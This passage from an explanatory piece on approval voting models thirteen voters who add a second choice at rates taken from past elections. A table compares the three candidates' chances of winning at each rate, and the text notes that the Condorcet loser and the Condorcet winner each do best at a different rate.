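Past elections can help with the last step. Suppose each of the thirteen voters marks their favourite and independently adds their second choice with the same probability. We can take that probability from the share of voters who marked more than one name in two of the elections above, and compare the results with those for a probability of one half.

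| Chance of adding the second choice | *a* wins | *b* wins | *c* wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21%, as in the Mathematical Association in 1987 | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| 33%, as in the St. Louis mayoral primary in 2025 | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| 50%, a coin toss | 11% | 86% | 3% |

The Condorcet loser is most likely to win at the mathematicians' rate, while the Condorcet winner is most likely to win at the St. Louis rate. Even these figures assume that supporters of all three candidates are equally willing to approve a second candidate, which was not true of the management scientists.
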